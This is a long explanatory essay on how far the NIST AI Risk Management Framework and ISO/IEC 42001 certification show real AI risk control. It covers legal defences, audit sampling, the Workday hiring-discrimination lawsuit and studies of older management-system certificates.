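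In the 2023 text, that instruction clearly affects Govern 3, which covers diversity and inclusion in the workforce and in teams that make decisions about risk. It may also affect the subcategory on the environmental impact of training models. As NIST reports it, the instruction does not mention fairness testing, which matters more to a courier. But a more varied team might have noticed what the lender missed about couriers, and catching such oversights was the practical argument for Govern 3.

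On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies have not yet adopted the term. The illustration with NIST's announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 remains the finished version until NIST completes the new one.

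NIST is also extending the framework to particular uses. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. As of mid-2026, the only profile Dhiman found for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software, was a proposal from outside NIST. The Cyber AI Profile is part of NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, not this one.

NIST may offer more practical help with incidents. Under Manage 4.3, organisations should track errors and tell the people affected, but the framework does not explain how. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the work ahead includes updating the agency's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what a model's developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

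### What "aligned with NIST" means

Dhiman calls the framework "widely adopted" and says that US agencies and government buyers increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, but gives no figure for how many organisations use it. Counting them would be difficult because adopters receive no certificate and need not register anywhere.

A survey could ask companies whether they use the framework, but a "yes" could mean very different things. One company might have worked through all 72 subcategories for every model it owns, while another might only have copied the four headings onto a slide. The second company's "yes" would not strictly be false, because NIST lets users select what suits them. It would be better to ask how many of a company's AI systems are in its inventory, when it last tested one on the people it affects, and whether a test has ever stopped a launch. Even then the company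 would be reporting on itself, and the person who fills in the survey is often responsible for making sure the company can answer "yes".

The same problem affects public claims. Dhiman calls the evidence that the framework produces "self-attested alignment", known in conformity assessment as a first-party claim. A company can also produce much of that evidence without doing anything new. In a credit-scoring example, Dhiman shows how a single set of documents, including bias evaluations and decision logs, can serve the NIST framework, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the EU's AI Act. This saves a lot of duplicated work, but Dhiman adds that satisfying one does not satisfy the others. For example, credit scoring counts as high-risk under EU law even if the company's own NIST-style assessment finds that little risk remains.

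A company can pay an outside firm to assess it against the framework and write a report. The firm can confirm that the inventory exists, interview the head of lending, and rerun the test on couriers to check the 30% figure. NIST recommends involving independent assessors, or at least internal experts who did not build the system. But NIST doesn't set a pass mark, so the outside firm has to use the client's tolerance or make up its own. If it uses the client's, a favourable report on the competitor with the 30-point limit would be accurate.

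So a reader of such a report needs to know which systems the firm examined, which subcategories it used, what limits applied and who set them. Without those details, a claim to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" shows little more than that the company knows about the framework.

### Can anyone fail it?

There are reasonable arguments for leaving so much open. NIST observes that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and that people can game or oversimplify metrics. One document for every industry could hardly set a limit on wrongful refusals, because that limit would mean nothing for a system that recommends music or reads X-rays. Small firms also have fewer people to do the work. If NIST had written strict requirements in 2023, many organisations would probably have ignored them, since nothing obliged them to comply, and some would already be out of date.

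But flexibility also suits organisations that would rather not know about their systems' risks. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, commented on the second draft that the framework should address profit incentives and differences in how much risk people tolerate. It also wanted more substantial guidance on whether to build a system at all. The final version does provide for an early decision on whether to go ahead, and for considering alternatives without AI. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself supply incentives. Documenting a risk does not change the fact that a lender earns interest on the salaried customers it approves and sees no loss from the couriers it turns away.

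It is therefore mostly true that nobody can fail the framework as a whole, but an organisation can fail to meet particular claims it makes using the framework. The lender's claim to have an inventory, for example, is either true or false. If the lender publishes a target profile that allows a gap of 5 points and a test finds a gap of 25, everyone can see that it has failed by its own standard. An organisation that is serious about the framework can make specific public claims like these so that others can easily see when it fails. NIST could encourage this with little effort by asking users to publish their tolerances, without choosing the numbers for them.

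### When following guidance becomes a legal defence

Once a law rewards companies for following the framework, it matters more whether they can fail to meet it. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, aimed to prevent discrimination by AI used in important decisions such as lending. Under the Act's affirmative defence, a company that had broken the law could escape liability by proving that it had found and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.

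The first condition mattered most, because a lender with a thorough risk file and an uncorrected model would have had no defence. But Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, as Dhiman reports, so companies can no longer rely on the defence in that law.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. Its prohibitions are narrower. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse outcome for one group is not enough to prove intent. A lender that forgot about couriers would therefore probably not need a defence. A company that does need one can rely on having discovered the violation itself. It can do so through an internal review, provided that it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. It is odd that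 the law names this profile rather than the main framework, because the profile is for generative AI and many of the systems the law covers only produce scores.

NIST's guidance may also gain legal weight where no statute mentions it. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's briefing on the Cyber AI Profile, suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to use the profile as a de facto benchmark for whether a company took enough care. They could use the AI framework in the same way. For example, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask why the lender never filled in Map 2.2, and it would be a weak defence to reply that the framework was voluntary.

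A Texas court applying the defence would find it hard to decide whether a company "substantially complies" with the profile, because the profile consists of two hundred suggested actions and NIST leaves each organisation to choose those that fit its own goals and priorities. The court would have to decide how many actions are enough, or whether a company can substantially comply if it skipped the one action relevant to the case.

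## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

A court would find ISO/IEC 42001 easier to apply, because it consists of requirements that an organisation can fail to meet. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 as a management-system standard for AI. Certification bodies can audit organisations against it and issue certificates. Certification is open both to organisations that build AI and to those that only use it, so a hospital and the supplier of its diagnostic software could each hold a certificate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one. So does Workday, a personnel software company that is defending a lawsuit over its AI hiring tools. More than 15,000 job applicants have joined the lawsuit.

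### What a certified company must do

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), contain the requirements. Other management-system standards share the same outline, so a company with a quality or security certificate will already have many of the required processes.

| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Consider what its AI systems are for, its role in relation to them and who has an interest in them, then set the scope |
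| 5. Leadership | Write an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess effects on people, set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide money, competent staff and controlled documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments |
| 9. Evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have senior managers review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes |

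Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. The organisation first sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies its risks, estimates how likely each one is and how it could affect the organisation, individuals and society, and compares the results with the criteria. Next it decides how to treat the risks and writes a treatment plan. A designated manager has to approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

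In its risk assessment, the organisation has to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", and it chooses those objectives itself. If the lender with the courier problem had only two objectives, to reduce defaults and to decide each application within a minute, it could honestly conclude that wrongly refusing couriers threatens neither.

The AI system impact assessment should catch this. In this separate process, the organisation determines how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. If the lender did this properly, it would have to record what happens to a courier whom the model refuses, even if the refusal cost the lender almost nothing. The assessment is probably the standard's most valuable requirement for people outside the company.

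To treat a risk, the organisation chooses controls (measures that change the risk) and checks them against the list in Annex A to make sure it has not left out any that are necessary. The Art of Service, a vendor of compliance material, counts 38 controls in the annex, nine of them about the life cycle of an AI system. Others deal with data, suppliers, staff roles and information for users.

The organisation does not have to use all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can leave out a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no outside rule requires it. Part of the lender's statement might look like this.

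| Control | Decision | The lender's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Effects on individuals and groups | Included | Refusals affect applicants |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Included | Every model must pass tests before release |
| A.7.4 Data quality | Included | Errors in repayment records would distort scores |
| A.8.3 A way for outsiders to report harm | Excluded | Applicants can use the general complaints line |
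| A.10.3 Suppliers | Excluded | The lender built the model itself |

A good auditor would question the two exclusions. Staff on a general complaints line may never pass complaints on to the analysts who maintain the model. And if the lender buys credit histories from a credit bureau, the bureau is a supplier, even if the lender built the model itself.

### No pass mark for the model

Under ISO/IEC 42001's control on verification and validation, an organisation defines how it will test its AI systems and which criteria it will use. The standard sets no threshold for accuracy, fairness or safety. Data quality, as the standard defines it, means that the data "meet the organization's data requirements for a specific context". Annex C of the Australian edition, *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (Standards Australia, 2023), suggests objectives that an organisation might adopt, including privacy, robustness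 and safety. The annex is "informative", which in standards language means that nobody has to follow it.

The lender would still fail an audit if it had no process for assessing its effects on applicants, if it skipped tests that its own procedure requires, or if no manager had accepted the remaining risk. It would not fail merely because its model wrongly refuses 30% of creditworthy couriers, provided that its own criteria allow this. ISO/IEC also acknowledges, in a note to its definition of a control, that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A company can therefore choose a sensible control and apply it properly without fixing the problem.

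The law does impose an outside limit. A certified organisation's AI policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, which for a lender include laws against discrimination. An auditor can check that the lender knows about those laws and has a process for complying with them, but a court would decide whether the model breaks them.

### One department or the whole company

An organisation chooses which parts of its business the management system covers. The scope could be a single department, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group. Under the standard's definitions, "top management" then means the people who run that department. A bank could have the team behind its customer-service chatbot certified, leave out credit scoring, and truthfully announce that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

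Starting with one team is reasonable and may help a company apply the standard better, but outsiders can easily assume that the certificate covers more than it does. According to the AIQI Consortium, a newly formed company may be able to get certified before it is fully operational, when it has hardly used its AI management system, as long as it can show that its policies and procedures exist.

Suppose the lender's certificate covers "the development and operation of AI systems for consumer lending at the Leeds office, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3". The scope includes both development and operation, so the audit should have examined how the lender builds models as well as how staff use them. Mortgages may not count as consumer lending, so the buyer should ask. An office in Manchester is outside the scope. The buyer should also check the expiry date, and whether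 an accreditation body recognises the certifier for this particular standard.

The reference to version 3 is easy to overlook, but the buyer needs that document to find out which controls the lender left out. Similarly, the main text of an older security certificate that EY CertifyPoint issued to Workday refers to a scoping section at the back and to a separately versioned and dated statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42001 only requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so a supplier can sometimes refuse to share them. A buyer offering a large contract will usually have a better chance of seeing them than a job applicant or a courier.

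ISO surveys valid certificates to its management-system standards every year, and buyers can look up accredited certificates in IAF CertSearch, an online database. The total number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be a poor measure of how much AI the standard covers, because a certificate for one department counts the same as one for a multinational.

### How the audit works

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certification bodies, sets a three-year cycle that starts with a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents, such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview people and inspect records for evidence that staff do what the documents describe. After certification, the auditors return at least once a year for surveillance audits, which cover only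 part of the management system. A fuller recertification audit must take place before the three years end.

When auditors find that an organisation has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. A minor one does not threaten the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. If the lender tested its model on all but one small customer group, that would probably be minor, and the lender could get its certificate once the certifier accepted a plan to fix it. If the lender never tested on new customer groups, that would probably be major, and the certifier would have to verify the correction before issuing a certificate. The public sees the certificate but usually not the list of nonconformities.

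ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, plus at least 24 hours of relevant training and some auditing experience. One year is short for someone who may have to judge how a company validates its models, but the team as a whole must know about bias, data quality and machine learning, and it can include technical experts. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

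ISO/IEC 42006 extends the usual ban on certifiers advising their clients to cover advice on AI, information security, data protection and risk management. Certifiers also may not outsource the certification work or do a client's internal audits, even if they call the audits "inspection" or "assessment". They may hold public training courses, and they may visit a client beforehand if the only purpose is to determine the scope and whether the client is ready.

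That last exception is probably hard to police. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a sales page, offers companies help "throughout the journey", from training and gap analysis to the certificate. In a gap analysis, a certifier is allowed to tell a client that it isn't ready but not to recommend how to become ready. The difference may be only a few sentences in a meeting.

Auditors do not automatically see the code or data. Before the audit, the certifier has to ask the client whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access. This is a reasonable compromise for an audit of management, but a company can therefore earn a certificate without any outsider examining its model. A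 buyer who cares about the model has reason to ask what the client withheld.

Even with full access, auditors have to sample. Suppose the lender has 200 records of model tests, 10 of which are faulty, and the auditor draws 10 at random. The chance that the first record is sound is 190 in 200. If it is, the chance that the second is also sound is 189 in 199, and so on down to 181 in 191 for the tenth. Multiplying these ten fractions gives a chance of about 59% that the auditor sees no faulty record. If the same proportion stays faulty and the auditor draws a fresh 10 at each of three annual visits, the chance of missing the problem every time is about 21%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty record in a single visit, the auditor would have to read 51 of the 200.

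Auditors do not have to sample at random, and a good auditor will check the records most likely to be wrong, such as those from the week before a launch. A single bad record is also enough for them to ask what caused it, and the organisation then has to deal with that cause. An audit is therefore much more likely to find a habit of cutting corners than a single bad record, such as the lender's forged form for couriers.

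### Why companies buy the certificate

DNV's page lists several reasons for getting certified, including public trust, more confident customers and a structured way to improve. A more practical reason it gives is that some customers will not do business with a supplier that lacks a certificate. The page adds that certification "verifies how your system is performing". DNV presumably means the management system, but a reader looking for information about AI could easily take it to mean the AI system.

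Workera, a company whose AI agents verify what employees can do, went further when it announced its own certificate. It told enterprises that they now had independent assurance about "the systems behind its agents" and could use Workera "with confidence". According to the same announcement, the auditor, Prescient Security, evaluated Workera's AI management system, including its risk management and development practices. Workera presents the certificate as a reason to rely on its agents, but the certificate does not show how often they misjudge somebody's skills, which an employer would want to know before using them.

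Certification labels seem to increase people's trust in AI. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label significantly increased participants' trust in the AI and their willingness to use it in both situations, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about the model's performance.

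The interviewees' doubts about performance were sensible. The survey result is more worrying, because a label can raise trust whether or not the product is any good, and people relied on it most where a mistake would do the most harm. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a product label like those Scharowski and colleagues studied, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. That statement is useful to anyone who reads the certificate, but most customers will see only the press release.

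### The case for the standard

ISO/IEC claims only that an organisation that conforms to its standard "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". Exaggerated claims about the standard come mostly from the people who sell certificates and the companies that buy them. Its drafters never said it would prove that a model is fair, so it would be unfair to criticise the standard for not doing so.

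Dayforce's *Trustworthy AI* (2026) argues that the certificate matters less than the work a company does long before the audit. Dayforce competes with Workday and holds the same certificate, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is plausible. A company preparing for certification has to consider what its AI systems are for, name people responsible for them and assess how they could affect the public. Many companies would never get round to this without a deadline and an outside check. Older standards such as ISO 9001 provide more evidence on whether the effort lasts.

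The certificate also avoids duplicated work. A software company with thousands of customers cannot let each of them interview its engineers, and most customers would not know what to ask. One competent audit can establish for all of them who is responsible and what happens when something goes wrong, leaving each customer to test the product for its own purpose. ISO/IEC 42006 similarly allows a separate scheme for certifying AI products to reuse the management-system certificate.

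A management system can also handle change better than a single test can. If the lender retrains its model every month, a fairness test from March is weak evidence about the model in September. A working procedure for testing every new version would cover both. But the AIQI Consortium warns that no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep performance consistent when a company retrains a model. Each company has to work out that part of the procedure itself.

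### Workday's certificate and the lawsuit

In June 2025, Workday (2025) announced that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the certification body Schellman. It had also received an attestation from Coalfire, an assessment firm, that its AI governance practices aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which has no pass mark. Workday called both "accreditations", though neither is one in the strict sense. It said in a blog post that it wanted both because the certificate demonstrates a commitment to quality in its overall governance, while the attestation concerns its approach to risk.

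The press release promised customers "unparalleled confidence" in how Workday develops AI. It also said the step "directly addresses any concerns" about how the company identifies and mitigates AI risks to fundamental human rights and safety. Coalfire's representative was more careful, praising Workday for explaining the design of its programme and providing clear documents and evidence of its practices.

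By then, Workday had been in court for more than two years. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its AI hiring tools. Every application failed, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a Dayton's BIN 1340 article that relays reporting by Reuters. Some applicants received rejections within hours, which the plaintiffs think points to automated screening.

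Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact. Under this theory, a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Job applicants usually sue employers rather than software suppliers, so the plaintiffs also had to explain why Workday was responsible. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an agent of its customers because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

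In May 2025, about four weeks before the press release, the judge allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Lawyers call this "certifying" a collective, which is unrelated to ISO certification and is not a finding that anyone discriminated. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the test at this stage as a "low bar". The timing of Workday's announcement was probably a coincidence, since no large company could prepare for and pass such an audit in four weeks. But Fortune (2025) reported the two awards directly after Workday's denial of the discrimination claims, so readers could easily take them as evidence for the defence.

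Three more named plaintiffs have since joined the case, and the claims now cover sex as well as race, age and disability. On 22 June 2026, the judge allowed claims under California's employment law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The judge threw out one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiff had not asked for permission to add it.

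In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which are summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one, Workday opposes the class action, which it says could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the age collective of more than 15,000 people.

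Workday's main defence is that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Employers choose whether to switch on the AI features and how to configure them, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. This is a serious argument, because the same feature could have very different effects at an employer that ignores it and one that follows it closely. But the software could still have influenced the results. If a recruiter receives 500 applications and has time to read only the 50 that the software ranks highest, the ranking determines which applicants the recruiter considers, even though the recruiter makes every decision.

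The company also says its tools look only at qualifications and do not use protected traits such as race or age. But software can disadvantage a group without using the trait itself if it relies on information correlated with that trait. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and another plaintiff alleges that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness such as medical leave. The parties still dispute whether Workday's tools did this.

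Some of Workday's criticisms concern gaps in the plaintiffs' evidence. It says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained for the case does not include it. Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

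That comparison is weaker than it looks. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. On those figures, employers made about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applications would end in rejection or no reply with or without AI. A better test would compare how often equally qualified older and younger applicants reach the next stage, both at employers with the feature on and at employers with it off.

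Neither the ISO/IEC certificate nor the NIST attestation contains such a comparison. Workday may have done one itself. The company says in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. If Workday published the results of those tests, with its methods and figures, they would be far more relevant to the lawsuit than a certificate that the company has a process for producing them.

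It is unclear whether the certificate covers all the disputed tools. The filings name three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built them. OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, names HiredScore as a system in the case. Workday's compliance page lists HiredScore under its information-security certificate but not under its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The ISO/IEC 42001 list does include broad product families such as Talent Management, which may well cover other recruiting features. The page is only a summary, so a customer who uses HiredScore should ask for the certificate's full scope.

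None of this means that Workday breached the standard or that its tools discriminate. ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit differences in outcomes between age groups, so Schellman could have been right that the management system met every requirement even if a jury later finds that a feature disadvantaged older applicants. The certificate could have helped Workday more against the claim that it meant to discriminate, since a company that pays outsiders to examine its safeguards seems less likely to have set out to do harm. But the judge has dismissed that claim, and the rest of the case concerns the tools' effects.

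Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants may have to bring their claims separately, which few could afford, and a court might never examine how the tools treat older applicants as a group.

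## What older management-system certificates achieved

Nobody yet knows whether companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate end up with better AI than companies without one. The standard is too new for a study of results, which needs several years of data from before and after certification. But older standards that share its structure cover quality, the environment, workplace safety and information security, and researchers have had decades to study some of them.

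The older certificates are very common. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary of certificate counts, lists about 1.47 million for ISO 9001 (quality), 676,000 for ISO 14001 (environment), 543,000 for ISO 45001 (workplace safety) and 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). The safety figure almost tripled in a year, which probably reflects a change in counting more than a real rise in certification.

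### Do certificates make workplaces safer?

Suppose careful warehouses have 4 injuries a year for every 100 workers and careless ones have 6. If only the careful ones get a certificate, certified warehouses will have a third fewer injuries per worker even if the certificate changes nothing. Researchers call this a selection effect. In that case, a customer could still use certificates to find a safer warehouse, but a government could not make warehouses safer by promoting them.

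The usual remedy is to pair each certified site with a similar uncertified one and compare how the two change, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries fall from 10 a year to 7.2 at a certified warehouse, and from 10 to 9 at a similar uncertified one. The researchers assume that the certified warehouse would also have gone to 9 without the certificate, so they credit the certificate with the drop from 9 to 7.2, which is 20%. The method still goes wrong if something else changes at the certified site at the same time. If a new manager buys machine guards and applies for a certificate in the same month, the researchers will credit the certificate with the effect of the guards.

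*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with matched companies that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

The injury result is weak, which is unsurprising for a standard that isn't about safety. The business results are more impressive but harder to attribute to the certificate, because a company that expects to grow has more reason to pay for one, and matching companies on past figures can't fully remove that difference. The study also did not set out to measure whether the adopters' products improved, which is what a customer would expect from a quality standard.

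Better evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They estimate that, relative to matched sites, certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20% and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

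Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee responsible for the safety standards, explained an earlier version of the study in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification company LRQA. Ten certification bodies gave the researchers the addresses and dates of just over 1,300 certifications. The injury data came from a survey that American workplaces must answer by law. Some earlier studies had instead asked managers whether they thought their certificate had worked.

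They also found a selection effect, with safer sites more likely to get certified. Each additional injury or illness at a site was associated with 21% lower odds of certification within the next two years, or 36% lower if the worker lost time. The sites that certified then became even safer.

The comparison used only about 300 certified sites, however, according to *Prioritizing people*, a report by BSI, another certifier. This is probably because the government surveys a sample of workplaces each year, and many certified sites were not in it at the right time. All the sites in the comparison were in the United States, which has 2,427 of the world's 543,000 ISO 45001 certificates by GlobalSTD's count, while China has about two thirds. BSI nevertheless said the research could "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard.

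A larger Danish study from the same year, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study found no improvement in reportable accidents overall either.

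If certification had cut severe accidents by a further 20%, the gap would have grown from 14% to about 31%. The margin of error for the Danish estimate of the gap after three years runs from 3% to 25%. This makes a benefit as large as the American one look unlikely in Denmark, but doesn't rule it out, because the starting gap is uncertain too. Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification, before the comparison began. Danish employers may also have already been doing some of the things that American employers start doing to get certified.

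Both studies support using the certificate to find a safer supplier, at least on average. That could change if customers start to insist on certification, because careless firms would then have to get certified too. However, Cottam mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which the organisations that chose certification had worse accident records than those that did not.

### Pollution and ISO 14001

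The environmental standard, ISO 14001, is a closer parallel to AI that affects loan or job applicants, because pollution, unlike workplace injuries, mostly harms people outside the company.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied ISO 14001 at over 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though ISO 14001 has limited power to monitor and punish companies that shirk (the "weak sword" of the title). The difference persisted after controls for other factors. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a companion study of about 3,700 facilities, they found that joining ISO 14001 also improved compliance with government regulations. They think companies join partly for the reputation that comes with membership.

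The facilities chose whether to certify, so a manager's commitment to cleaner production could explain both the certificate and the lower emissions. An average can also hide large differences between sites. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, a study of American makers of transportation equipment by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, found that certification significantly reduced on-site toxic releases only among the 10% of sites that released the most. It did not reduce off-site releases. The heaviest polluters probably had the most waste they could cut cheaply. People living near a plant that pollutes less therefore can't infer much from its certificate.

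### Responsible Care and symbolic adoption

By contrast, the American chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began with no outside auditors. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after several accidents, the worst of which killed thousands of people at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

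Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. One of them required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy this by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

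King and Lenox tracked the emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect from its size and type of production. They then compared the members of Responsible Care with the rest of the industry.

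Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members, so membership was, if anything, a sign of higher pollution. This makes sense, because a company that people already suspect has more to gain from a good label. Large companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to belong (King and Lenox measured name recognition by asking business students which companies they recognised).

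The study found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) put the result more strongly, reporting that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. The comparison may understate the programme's effect. Responsible Care asked members to check and train their suppliers and customers, and if that worked, some non-members would have become cleaner because of the programme. The programme also covered more than toxic emissions, and may have improved things that emissions data do not measure, such as emergency planning.

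King and Lenox suggest that some companies adopted the programme symbolically, without making the necessary changes. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. An organisation can then keep the structure separate from its daily work, so that it looks modern and responsible without disrupting that work. The hypothetical lender, which had a signed form but an untested model, is an example of this decoupling.

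A company can adopt a standard symbolically without anyone lying. A chemical company's head office might sincerely believe in its new waste policy while its plant managers, who still have the same production targets, keep handling waste as before. King and Lenox note that the result is the same whether the cause is deception or naivety. They also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike.

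Outside audits make it harder, but not impossible, to adopt a standard only on paper. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found a small group of certified workplaces with many systematic safety processes but few specific preventive activities. Such a workplace might have an excellent procedure for reporting hazards but no guard on a saw. The study calls this pattern a possible sign of "window dressing". Because the workplaces reported on themselves, the real number that fit it could well be higher.

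Responsible Care now has outside checks too. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo them, and members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, the 6% fall can't show whether the programme helped. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle that the whole chemical industry was already getting cleaner during the period he and King studied, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

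### Information security, measured in share prices

ISO/IEC 27001 is the closest of the older standards to ISO/IEC 42001, because it also concerns software and data, and many companies hold both certificates. There seems to be no good study of whether companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001 suffer fewer security breaches.

Most research on the international information security management standard has examined why companies adopt it and what gets in their way, according to *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, a Finnish study by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen from June 2026. A few studies have looked at how adopting it relates to a company's share price or finances. Özmen and colleagues describe four of these. A fifth, the 2019 conference paper *The stock market impact of information security*, covers 76 certifications between 2001 and 2018.

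| Sample | Result after certification |
|---|---|
| 32 US companies | No significant effect on share prices |
| 25 companies in Europe and the US | No evidence of a benefit to share prices |
| 111 announcements | Share prices rose |
| 76 certifications in several countries | Share prices did worse than expected |
| 143 companies listed in the US | Better profitability and labour productivity |

These results are hard to reconcile, and none of them measures security. Investors cannot inspect a company's network any more than its customers can. They may also react to the time and expense, since a certificate typically takes 6 to 18 months to obtain and can cost more than €50,000, or they may wonder why the company suddenly felt the need for one.

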